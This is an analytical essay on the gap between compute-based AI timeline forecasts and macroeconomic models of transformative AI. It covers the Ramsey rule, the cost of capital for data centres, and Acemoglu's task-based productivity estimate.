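# The gap between AI forecasting and macroeconomic modelling of transformative AI

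## What technology forecasters and macroeconomists each assume

Technology forecasters and macroeconomists both try to work out how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the economy. Forecasters project the computing power behind AI systems and the abilities that come with it, usually to predict when those abilities will arrive. Macroeconomists study economy-wide output, saving, investment and interest rates, and they usually estimate a growth rate. Published estimates of AI's effect on growth differ greatly.

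*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth. The lowest, 0.07 percentage points a year, is from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT. The investment bank Goldman Sachs forecasts 1.5 points. No forecast in the list falls between 2.8 points and the 18 points in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024). The highest, 30 points, is from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that links AI development to the economy. People inside the AI companies tend towards the upper end. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15% a year, according to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* By comparison, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* puts the usual medium-run forecast for US growth at 2.0%. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, compared with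 a little over four years at 18% and under three at 30%.

These numbers measure different things. Acemoglu estimates the productivity gain over ten years from AI that affects under 5% of work tasks. Korinek and Suh describe an economy in which machines learn to do every human task over 20 years, and growth then settles at 18%. GATE's 30% is growth in world output by 2035 under the model's default settings. Ege Erdil, its lead author, does not personally expect growth like that in the United States over ten years. The two largest figures are total growth rates, although Cunningham's column is meant for growth above normal. Subtracting the 2% growth in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario from their 18% leaves about 16 percentage points.

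AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the difference between Acemoglu's and Korinek's estimates at 25-fold, but it gets this figure by dividing a yearly rate (18%) by a ten-year total (0.71%). The ratio of the yearly rates is about 250. The essay is more useful on the causes of the difference, which it attributes to disagreements about which tasks AI can learn, how far institutions slow its adoption, and whether it can automate innovation. These all matter, but none of them concerns how a boom of this size would affect interest rates or how much people would save while waiting for it.

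### Transformative AI and AI timelines

Much of the gap between the estimates comes from differences in the kind of AI each author has in mind. *Transformative AI* means AI able to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The idea goes back to the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, and others have since defined it more precisely in different ways. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines it as AI that either pushes growth in world output above 30% a year or causes human extinction. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) defines it as AI that makes machines a close enough substitute for workers that the accumulation of machines can drive growth on its own. Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, growing at 18%, meets the second definition but not the first.

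*Explosive growth* usually means growth at about ten times recent rates. Some authors reserve the phrase for growth whose rate keeps rising, which is a stronger claim.

An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Timelines can change quickly. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which is based on computing power, put the median date for transformative AI at 2050, and two years later she moved it to 2040, as Chow and colleagues recount. Many such forecasts rely on *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Korinek (2024) calculates in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that effective compute had grown tenfold a year, because the computing power used to train leading systems had grown fourfold a year and algorithms had become about two and a half times more efficient a year. Someone has to pay for the growth in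 computing power, so it is an economic quantity even when a forecaster extrapolates it as a straight line.

### Four ways for AI to enter a production function

Growth models start from a production function, a formula that turns an economy's inputs into its output. A simple one is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), L is labour, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, roughly a third. The remaining term, A, is *total factor productivity* (TFP): output per unit of labour and capital combined. If A rises by 1%, the same people with the same machines produce 1% more.

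The simplest way to include AI is to raise A. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements did this. Based on earlier estimates, they assumed that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to yearly productivity growth for a decade, then calculated the effects on output, investment and inflation. A rise in A also increases output indirectly, because a richer economy builds more capital. When α is a third, a 1% rise in A eventually raises output per worker by 1/(1−α)%, or about 1.5%. This multiplier is modest, and the formula leaves out where the AI came from and what it cost.

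Economists can also model AI as a new kind of capital, with chips, data centres and robots forming a stock separate from K. The economy has to build this stock out of current output and replace it as it wears out, so its price matters. As long as the machines still need people to work with them, each additional unit adds less output than the one before, and accumulation alone cannot keep growth high. Korinek and Suh consider computing hardware that can perform only certain tasks. It earns very high returns while it is scarce. Once there is enough of it, its returns fall to those of other capital, though this may take a long time.

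The results change character when AI substitutes for labour. Write M for the work that machines do in place of people:

Y = A × K^α × (L + M)^(1−α)

While machine labour M is small relative to human labour L, the economy grows as it did before. Once M is much larger than L, an economy can double both capital K and M by building more of them, which nearly doubles output, so the supply of people no longer limits growth. Trammell and Korinek show the extreme case, where machines can replace workers everywhere at a fixed rate. Growth then depends on how many machines one machine can build in a year and on how much of the output people reinvest. If that building rate keeps improving, the growth rate rises year after year. Korinek and Suh reach a similar result with a different model. They rank tasks by how much computation each needs, and automation moves up the ranking until no task remains that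 only a person can do.

Last, AI can produce ideas. Here it acts on the growth of A. In a common form of the research equation,

growth of A = c × L^λ / A^β

L now stands for researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much a larger research force speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as knowledge advances. If machines replace researchers, the research force can grow as fast as the stock of computers. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production is a more reliable way to accelerate growth dramatically than automating research. Depending on λ and β, automating research alone might have only a moderate effect on long-run growth, or it might cause a more explosive rise than automating production alone. They also note that many studies of AI and growth cover only production and leave out research.

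The choice among the four largely determines a study's result. A study that raises A by a small assumed amount cannot produce explosive growth, however carefully that amount is chosen. A study that lets M grow without limit will almost always produce explosive growth, unless some other input, such as land or energy, runs short.

A second choice is which variables the model explains. The modeller sets the value of an *exogenous* variable from outside the model, while the model itself determines the value of an *endogenous* one. Automation is exogenous in one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, where engineers make robots cheaper for reasons the model does not cover, which leads to automation. It is endogenous in another, where the cost of a robot never changes but ordinary growth keeps raising wages until firms find robots worth building. Korinek and Suh treat their frontier of automation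 as exogenous. They assume it advances at a steady exponential rate, modelled on the historical growth of computing, whatever happens to the rest of the economy.

### Interest rates and the Ramsey rule

The *real interest rate* is the interest rate minus expected inflation. A lender who earns 5% while prices rise by 3% gains about 2% in purchasing power. The *neutral rate*, also called the natural rate or r-star, is the real interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows an economy running at capacity. Central banks can't observe it directly, so they estimate it. Lenzu (2026), at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lists it among the benchmarks that AI may shift.

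The standard link between growth and the real rate is the *Ramsey rule*:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ (rho) is impatience, and σ (sigma) is how strongly people want to smooth their consumption over time. Suppose someone can give up one unit of consumption today to get 1 + r units next year. Next year's units are worth less to them for two reasons. They are impatient, which lowers the value by ρ. They also expect to be richer by g, and an extra unit means less to a richer person, which lowers the value by about σ times g. People will lend only if the interest rate makes up for both.

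Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. Growth of 1% then implies a real rate of 2%, which is roughly normal, while growth of 30% implies a real rate of 31%, which no advanced economy has ever had. (They write the rule with the inverse of σ, which makes no difference when σ is 1.) The implied rate depends heavily on σ, and economists disagree about its value. Chow and colleagues regard 0.5 to 5 as the usual range, so growth of 30% could imply a real rate from 16% to 151%.

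Under the same rule, Korinek and Suh's 18% growth rate implies a real interest rate of 40%, because they set impatience at 4% and σ at 2 (4 + 2 × 18). Their settings also imply that people save 56% of everything the economy produces, a rate with few parallels in history. These figures are consistent within the model, where a machine yields half its own value in output each year and loses a tenth to wear, leaving the 40% return that savers require. But anyone who quotes the 18% is implicitly accepting the interest rate and saving rate too. The 18% follows from the productivity of machines, their rate of wear and the two preference settings, and does not depend on the speed of the transition.

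The simple form of the Ramsey rule leaves out risk. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), built a model with risk and with households that differ from one another. In it, the return on safe assets falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%, while the extra return on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. It is therefore debatable whether faster growth raises or lowers interest rates, at least on safe bonds. The relationship also changes with the time horizon, because a real rate above neutral slows growth over a year or two, but over decades causation runs mostly the other way and faster expected growth raises the real rate.

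### The loop

These relations form a loop. Better AI raises the growth people expect, which changes interest rates and how much people save. Those change how much companies invest in computing, and that investment changes how good AI becomes. The loop also contains a shorter one that doesn't depend on expectations, in which AI raises output today and so leaves more to spend on computing tomorrow.

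The third step works through the *user cost of capital*, the yearly cost of holding a piece of equipment. This is roughly the equipment's price multiplied by the sum of the interest and depreciation rates. When the interest rate rises, a data centre has to earn more each year to justify its construction. Saving also affects investment, because what households do not consume is available to invest. Trammell and Korinek point out that the saving rate may rise or fall as interest rates climb, and that automation also affects it by shifting income from wage earners towards owners of capital, who tend to save more.

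Timing may be the hardest part. In Korinek and Suh's automated economy, a 40% interest rate does no harm because machines earn enough to pay it. But Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds that beliefs about transformative AI could push interest rates up well before any breakthrough. Companies would then pay higher rates on hardware that does not yet earn boom-time returns. Those rates would slow the building of the computers the breakthrough depends on, while the prospect of enormous profits would speed it up. Nobody can tell which effect is larger by studying each one separately.

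Each field tends to look at part of the circle:

| Link | Technology forecasters usually | Macroeconomists usually |
|---|---|---|
| AI → expected growth | stop at a date for some capability | calculate growth from an assumed gain in productivity or an assumed path of automation |
| Expected growth → interest rates and saving | leave it out | include it in models of growth and asset prices |
| Interest rates and saving → investment in computing | extend the trend in spending | model investment in general, seldom in computing |
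| Investment in computing → better AI | model it in detail | fix the progress of AI from outside |

These are tendencies, with exceptions on both sides. Tom Davidson based his 2023 AI timeline, which Chow and colleagues describe, on the kind of growth model economists use. GATE has an AI module and a macroeconomic module, and part of the macroeconomic module's output feeds back into the AI module. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that nobody had previously combined a compute-based account of AI, a theory of automation and a growth model with endogenous investment.

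That last statement bears on the claim that the transition to transformative AI is *under-analysed*. Taken loosely, the claim is false, since there is plenty of writing on AI and the economy, enough for Cunningham to fill a table. Many researchers still call for more. *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025), a set of conference notes, lists "We need more forecasts of economic impacts" first. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, asked for deeper research in the statement behind Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Such appeals are weak evidence that the subject is under-analysed, because researchers nearly always want more research in their own field. ProMarket summarises a more specific complaint from Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron, that economists estimate growth, jobs and prices in isolation, with no common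 framework to reconcile the estimates.

The claim worth testing is the even narrower one that few studies of transformative AI solve for AI progress, expected growth, interest rates, saving and investment in computing together. Finding a good number of models that do so would count against it. The gap would also hardly matter if the missing links proved too weak to change forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive or how fast the economy will grow.

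## Compute-based AI timelines and the cost of capital

A forecaster who uses computing power to predict when transformative AI will arrive has to assume how much computing power someone will buy. In most of economics, investment depends on the *cost of capital*, the return that lenders and shareholders demand, which rises and falls with interest rates. The best-known compute-based forecasts of 2020 to 2026 model spending in different ways, but none uses an interest rate as an input.

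### Cotra's schedule and Davidson's wake-up rule

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train a system with the abilities of a human brain, and when somebody could afford it. In the report, hardware gets cheaper over time, algorithms need less computation, and the budget of the largest project grows on a fixed schedule. The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending on the largest run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. After that it grows with GDP, at 3% a year. With US output at about $21 trillion in 2020, spending reaches the 1% cap in the early 2040s, at roughly $400 billion per training run.

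*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* says Cotra got the doubling time by estimating what companies would be willing to spend on a whole project and what share would go to the final training run. She anchored the cap to the Manhattan and Apollo projects. The article objects that the schedule assumes investors can plainly see the reward for building a transformative model, which looks more like an upper bound than a central case.

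The cap is a financing limit only in the loose sense that it represents what a society would pay. It would stay at 1% of GDP whether borrowing cost 1% or 15%, and the budget would still double every two years until it reached the cap. With hardware prices halving every two and a half years and algorithms halving the computation required in about two, this growth in spending supplies more than a third of the growth in effective compute until the cap binds.

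Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, comes closer to economics. It estimates how long the world would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that the second kind of system needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. To work out how quickly the world would achieve that increase, he built a growth model, which the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* presents as a combination of Cotra's framework and economists' models of automation.

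In this model, better AI automates more tasks, and its greater economic impact attracts investment that produces still better AI. But spending follows a rule Davidson chose, in which investors "wake up" and spending starts to grow faster once AI can automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. Companies in the model don't compare their expected profit with the cost of capital. Davidson called this a significant weakness and cautioned that AI companies might capture so little of the value they create that they could not raise the money for training runs much above $5 billion, even after investors had woken up. The *Takeoff speeds report* also says in a footnote that heavy demand for chips could drive their price back up, but that Davidson had not analysed how much.

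Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, allow a rough estimate of how much a halt in spending growth would delay the transition. In the decade before, effective compute in the largest training runs had grown by about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) a year, half of it from higher spending. During the transition, Davidson expected 1.3 orders a year, with only 0.3 from spending, because budgets and the supply of chips would run into limits while AI accelerated research. At that pace, his median gap of 3.5 orders takes 2.7 years to cross. If spending stopped growing and nothing else changed, it would take 3.5 years. This probably understates the delay, because the research that makes chips cheaper and algorithms better also needs funding.

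Of the models that build on this work, only *GATE* has a planner who chooses how much to invest in AI by weighing present against future consumption.

### AI 2027 and the forecasts that followed it

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. The scenario's figures for computing power come from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which bases its projection on manufacturing capacity rather than budgets. Two production steps limit the supply of AI chips: advanced packaging, which connects processors to memory, and the manufacture of the high-bandwidth memory itself. Dean expects capacity in both to double each year, then divides that growth by 1.2 because manufacturing is getting harder, so the quantity of chips grows by a factor of about 1.65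 a year. Chip performance for a given size also improves by a factor of 1.35 a year. Together, these rates raise the world's stock from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 processors in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.

Dean calculates spending last, from the number of chips and their price. The chips made in 2027 amount to 60 million H100-equivalents at about $15,000 each, or $900 billion, and Dean puts total spending on AI data centres that year at $1 trillion. Spending therefore does not limit how many chips companies can buy. Dean expects the builders to have a reason to pay because AI developers will have revenues in the tens of billions of dollars. Finance also affects who gets the chips. Dean gives Anthropic less computing power than OpenAI in 2024 because it had fewer users and less revenue, and therefore less access to capital, and expects Meta's share to slip because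 its revenue would not justify building as aggressively. Dean does not use an interest rate to estimate either total spending or each company's share of the chips.

At the end of the year, AI Futures Project replaced the scenario's timelines model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which relies on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. The model extends the upward trend in time horizons until AI could replace all of a company's programmers, a milestone the group calls an automated coder. It then adjusts the trend for changes in research inputs, including computing power and staff.

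Here the group came closer than Dean had to accounting for the cost of capital. It wrote that limits on investment, chip production, recruiting and energy would keep inputs from growing at the same rates forever. Slower growth in computing power and staff pushed the expected date of a superhuman coder back by about a year, out of a total shift of about five years. But the forecasters set the slowdown in advance as a series of numbers, so a doubling of interest rates would change nothing in the model until somebody edited the series.

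The forecasters also seldom updated the input series. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two new ways to date the automated coder, but Brendan Halstead noted that the input series had not changed since December, although he had come to expect more capital spending than he did then. One of the new methods uses the leading AI company's revenue as a measure of capability, not as a source of money for buying computers. The forecasters estimate how revenue rises with capability, guess how much a company would earn when it has an automated coder, and estimate when revenue will reach that level.

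The same update states that its forecasts assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption is mainly meant to exclude government attempts to slow AI down. Read strictly, it also excludes expensive credit, which is not a technical obstacle. On that reading, omitting interest rates is not an error, but the forecasts then estimate how soon engineers could make this progress if they had the money, and a separate forecast is needed for whether they will get it.

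The dates have moved a good deal. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029 when the model came out. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and by August it had moved to November 2027. The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold, a possibility their most aggressive earlier forecast had given less than a 4% chance. They all now expect that an AI system able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They made their forecasts by extending trends in research skill, productivity and the share of research tasks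 that AI performs, or by keeping only the runs of the December model that match METR's estimate. None of these methods uses the cost or availability of finance as an input.

### How much a compute slowdown delays AI

If computing power contributed little to AI progress, it would hardly matter what forecasters assumed about the money. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, provide the most direct estimate of how much it contributes. Their model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon, Y, depend on effective compute:

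Y = F(A × C)

C is the computing power used for training and A is the quality of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F can be almost any smooth function. The other equation describes how algorithms improve:

growth of A = c × E^λ / A^β

This is the research equation from growth economics, with the same exponents but with computing power for experiments, E, in place of researchers.

Suppose E grows at a steady rate. The growth of A settles down only when the top and bottom of the fraction rise equally fast, which happens when A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. With computing power growing as quickly as it has, this takes months rather than decades, so Whitfill and colleagues ignore the adjustment period. They also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of total research computing. It follows that

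growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of computing power

where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months while computing power also grew at a steady rate. Both growth rates were constant, so ε must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of time horizons.

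The estimates suggest that time horizon grows almost in proportion to computing power. With ε at about 0.45 and λ/β at about 0.95 for OpenAI, ten times as much computing power gives a time horizon nearly eight times as long. Half of that effect comes from better algorithms, which in this model also need computing power.

The researchers tested whether ε is constant using two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share algorithms. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, and for 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. The line flattened somewhat at the top. Two families are not much evidence, and the researchers do not regard the test as decisive.

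They based the forecast on OpenAI's projection of its computing spending up to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its past rate, and that growth after 2030 would continue at the final year's pace. On this path, computing power follows its past trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. AI that can do month-long software tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slowdown.

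If the flattening at the top of the line is real, the delays are longer. In a version of the model that allows for it, the week-long task is delayed by seven years, compared with two in the main version. Adding human researchers to the model makes less difference. With them included, halving the growth of computing power cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

The most important assumption is that researchers, human or artificial, can't improve algorithms faster without more computing power for experiments. This rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI improves its own algorithms at an accelerating pace on a fixed stock of chips. The AI Futures Project allows for that possibility, and in most of its simulations software contributes the majority of progress towards human-level AI. So the two groups disagree about how much a shortage of chips would slow AI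 progress. METR's November estimate partly supports the AI Futures Project's view, since it attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI's own work. The estimate doesn't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic's supply of chips was growing over the same period.

Whitfill and co-authors' model has no interest rate either. OpenAI's projection presumably reflects what the company thinks it can raise, so the forecast includes an assumption about financing, but users can't change that assumption separately. One practical advantage is that the model's web version accepts any path of spending in dollars, so an economist could enter an investment forecast and get a timeline.

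A more recent projection points to a milder slowdown. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* calculates that OpenAI's plans for 2027 imply data-centre capacity growing perhaps 2.5 times a year, down from 3 times a year from 2023 to 2025. If research computing slowed by the same proportion, the growth of time horizons would fall by about a sixth.

### What a higher interest rate would do

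The link that all these forecasts leave out runs from the interest rate to the quantity of chips. Suppose a company buys equipment at price P with borrowed money, uses it for a year and sells it. It pays interest of r × P. If the equipment loses a fraction δ of its value over the year, the company also loses δ × P on the sale. The user cost for the year is therefore

user cost = P × (r + δ)

A company that pays with its own cash bears the same cost, because it gives up the return it could have earned elsewhere.

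Suppose the real interest rate rises from 4% to 12%. In the illustrative numbers that follow, chips are assumed to lose 25% of their value a year and buildings and power plants 3%, and taxes are left out. The figure for chips is at least plausible, because in Dean's projections the cost of a unit of AI computing falls by about 26% a year between 2023 and 2027, and old chips have to compete with the cheaper new ones.

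| | Chips | Buildings and power plants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of value per year | 25% | 3% |
| User cost at 4% interest | 29% of price | 7% of price |
| User cost at 12% interest | 37% of price | 15% of price |
| Increase in user cost | 28% | 114% |
| Equipment that a fixed yearly budget supports | 22% less | 53% less |

The rise is 8% of the purchase price in both columns. It matters more for the power plant because wear adds little to its cost.

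According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, having 22% less computing power sets a buyer back by about three months. If buildings and power equipment make up 30% of the investment and chips the rest, the setback is about four months. Even the 40% interest rate in Korinek and Suh's automated economy would raise the user cost of chips only to 65% of their price, which would delay the buyer by less than a year. On this evidence, forecasters can leave the interest rate out of the price of chips with little effect on their timelines.

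That calculation holds the budget fixed, but compute-based timelines depend on budgets that multiply over time. A one-off fall in the quantity of chips delays every milestone by the same few months, whereas slower growth in spending delays later milestones by more than earlier ones. In Whitfill and co-authors' model, a capability four years away on the current trend would be eight years away if the growth of computing power halved today.

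Interest rates affect that growth by changing the value investors place on distant profits. A dollar received in ten years is worth 68 cents today at an interest rate of 4% (1/1.04¹⁰), and 32 cents at 12%. The eventual profit therefore has to be 2.1 times as large at 12% to justify the same investment. Higher rates do the most harm to investments like an AI company that loses money now and promises enormous profits in the 2030s. Larger expected profits may offset the heavier discounting if rates rise because people expect an AI boom, but not if they rise for another reason, such as government borrowing.

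Omitting higher interest rates changes the forecast by months if they only make equipment more expensive, and could change it by years if they make investors unwilling to keep doubling their commitments. The size of the effect therefore depends on how investors respond, which Cotra's schedule, Dean's factories and OpenAI's spending plan don't show.

### When forecasters can afford to ignore it

The case for leaving out interest rates is stronger for forecasts with shorter horizons. A dollar due in one year is worth 96 cents today at a 4% interest rate and 89 cents at 12%, a difference that would seldom change an investment decision. Companies have also already committed much of the money for the data centres that will open in the next year. The cost of capital therefore matters very little to the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, who expect the decisive step in 2027.

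The cost of capital matters more in the later, less discussed parts of their forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Eli Lifland's median for the automated coder was January 2030, but he gave a one-in-ten chance that it would come after October 2070. Halstead gave the same chance that it would come after January 2050. In those futures, AI companies have to raise money for decades at whatever interest rates prevail. The recent revision makes such futures less likely but doesn't rule them out.

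Construction times can also lengthen AI timelines. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of computing power adds a year to the time between deciding to invest and having the chips. It also expects investors to scale up in steps because returns are uncertain, so the forecast includes a financial motive but still no interest rate. If compute triples every year, a tenfold increase takes about two years, and an extra year of waiting would cut growth to roughly 2.1 times a year. Longer waits also increase interest costs. A dollar spent three years before a data centre opens has cost $1.12 by opening day at 4% interest and $1.40 at 12%.

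Forecasters can also point out, correctly, that interest is a small part of the cost of chips (see the table), because chips wear out or become obsolete so quickly. But as data centres get bigger, their owners have to build more things that last. Dean's projections imply that each dollar of AI computing will need about 40% more electrical capacity in 2027 than in 2023, because the price of computing falls faster than its power use. Where the grid can't supply that capacity, someone has to build power stations and transmission lines, which take decades to pay for themselves. The right-hand column of the table then applies to a growing share of the total cost.

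Large cash flows also offer protection, because a company that pays for data centres out of profits doesn't need a lender's approval, and its managers may accept a lower return than the market would. Dean expects the leading AI company's revenue to overtake its computing costs in 2026, at $45 billion against $40 billion, and to reach $140 billion against $100 billion in 2027. The company has other expenses, so the difference is not all profit, but the forecast suggests it could soon pay for much of its own growth. The protection ends when spending exceeds cash flow and the company has to borrow, because lenders then set the terms and charge risky borrowers a premium on top of the general interest rate. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that current trends can continue to the end of the decade, but it counts a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why they might not.

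Some of the people who pay for AI want more than a financial return. A company may think that coming second would ruin it, and a government may see a threat to national security. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* takes this to mean investment in computing at a share of GDP similar to the peak of that project or of Apollo. A government with such a motive would not cancel the programme if its borrowing costs rose from 4% to 12%. Private companies can act on the same motive only while their shareholders agree. Bondholders receive the same interest whether the company wins the race or comes second, provided it can still pay, so the prize for winning does less to sustain spending when more of it is financed by debt.

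## Acemoglu's estimate and the official projections built on it

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) gives the best-known cautious estimate from macroeconomics. It estimates how many work tasks AI will make cheaper within ten years and by how much, then multiplies the two. On the published figures, AI raises total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66% over the whole decade. Unlike the forecasts in the previous section, which track computing power closely but leave out interest rates, the calculation does not include computing power. It also holds the return on capital fixed. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Central Bank (ECB) and others have since adapted the calculation.

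### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

gain in TFP = share of GDP from the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

Suppose invoicing accounts for 2% of GDP and new software makes it 10% cheaper. TFP then rises by 0.2%. Cheaper invoicing also changes prices, wages and the work clerks do, but the direct saving is nearly the whole effect. In a competitive economy, workers and machines are already roughly where they are worth most, so moving a few of them elsewhere changes total output very little. Economists can therefore estimate the gain without knowing how firms will reorganise.

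That reasoning holds only for small changes. Large cost savings shift spending between tasks, which changes the GDP shares in the formula. Acemoglu assumes that tasks complement one another, so doing one very cheaply is little use without the others. Under that assumption, as AI makes some tasks cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to the tasks it has not improved.

Acemoglu describes four ways for AI to raise productivity. It can take over tasks from people, help people with tasks they keep, improve machines in tasks that are already automated, or create new tasks. He counts the first two. He leaves out the third because generative AI affects different tasks from earlier automation, and the fourth because new tasks are hard to measure and AI companies are not concentrating on them. He also leaves out AI's effects on scientific research because he thinks large advances of that kind are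 unlikely within ten years.

### Where the four inputs come from

The calculation begins with the share of work that AI could affect. Eloundou and colleagues (at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*) had GPT-4 estimate how much of each of 19,265 work tasks a language model could take on, with help from software that developers might build around it. Acemoglu drops every task in which AI could handle half the activities or less, groups the rest into occupations and weights the occupations by their pay. The result is 20% of US wages, which he treats as 20% of GDP.

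The next input is the share of exposed tasks that firms can automate at a profit. Acemoglu uses 23%, which Svanberg and colleagues estimated for tasks exposed to computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. He applies this figure to all the exposed tasks, including writing, programming and customer service. He acknowledges that this is "not an innocuous step", but he had no comparable estimate for other kinds of AI.

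The 23% figure also leaves out future falls in the cost of computing, which is a weakness because the calculation covers ten years. If the cost of computer vision fell by 10% a year, the share would be about 30% and the TFP gain about 0.9%. Acemoglu considers that pace aggressive. In Dean's projections, described in the previous section, the cost of AI computing falls by about 26% a year, although computing is only part of what a firm pays to automate a task.

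Multiplying 20% by 23% gives 4.6% of GDP. The saving on those tasks, 27%, is the average from two experiments. Noy and Zhang gave office workers writing tasks that take 20 to 30 minutes, and those who had ChatGPT-3.5 finished 40% faster. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed customer service staff while their employer introduced an AI assistant, and found that staff resolved customers' problems 14% faster with it. Acemoglu's main estimate leaves out a third experiment, in which Peng and colleagues found that programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a task 56% faster, but the task suited the tool unusually well. Including this experiment raises the TFP gain to 0.89%.

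These are savings on labour, which is only part of the cost of a task, so the last input is labour's share of costs. It explains why two versions of the result are in circulation. The working paper used 0.57 and the published version uses 0.535, and nothing else in the multiplication changed:

working paper: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071, or 0.71%

published version: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

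Both estimates come to about 0.07 percentage points a year, so the revision hardly matters. Of the four inputs, the labour share is the best measured, and the 23% share of exposed tasks that firms could profitably automate has the weakest basis. If firms could profitably automate every exposed task, the total gain would be about 3%.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Easy tasks, such as boiling an egg or writing a routine that either runs or crashes, have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard on both counts. AI has to learn from what doctors usually do, without data on which of them were right, and Acemoglu expects it to perform about as well as the average doctor. He classifies about 73% of exposed work as easy and assumes that AI saves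 7% of labour costs on the rest. These assumptions lower his estimate of the TFP gain to 0.53%.

No experiment supports the 7%, which is half the saving found in customer service. AI Frontiers proposes a test based on wages. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses' and teachers' pay does not, AI is automating only easy tasks. If pay gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining could explain, AI is automating hard tasks too. The gaps were not narrowing in May 2026, but AI had already passed medical licensing and bar exams, which supposedly test hard tasks.

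### From productivity to GDP, with the return on capital held fixed

GDP rises more than TFP because of the multiplier for new capital described in the first section. With capital's share of income at 43%, Acemoglu's multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.43), or 1.75, and GDP ends the decade 1.16% higher (0.93% with the allowance for hard tasks). He then assumes a larger investment response, like the one that followed earlier waves of automation, which raises the GDP gain to between 1.4% and 1.56%.

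In Acemoglu's model, the interest rate (the return that investors require) can rise as the capital stock grows, but his calculation holds it constant. He notes that a sizeable investment boom would probably push it up. The simplification is harmless with gains this small, because an extra 0.12 to 0.16 percentage points of annual GDP growth would raise the real interest rate by roughly the same amount under the Ramsey rule with σ at 1. It would matter more if the inputs were much larger.

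### How official bodies changed the inputs

Most of the later studies keep the method but change its inputs, so their results show how much the estimate depends on each input. Cunningham summarises what each study did.

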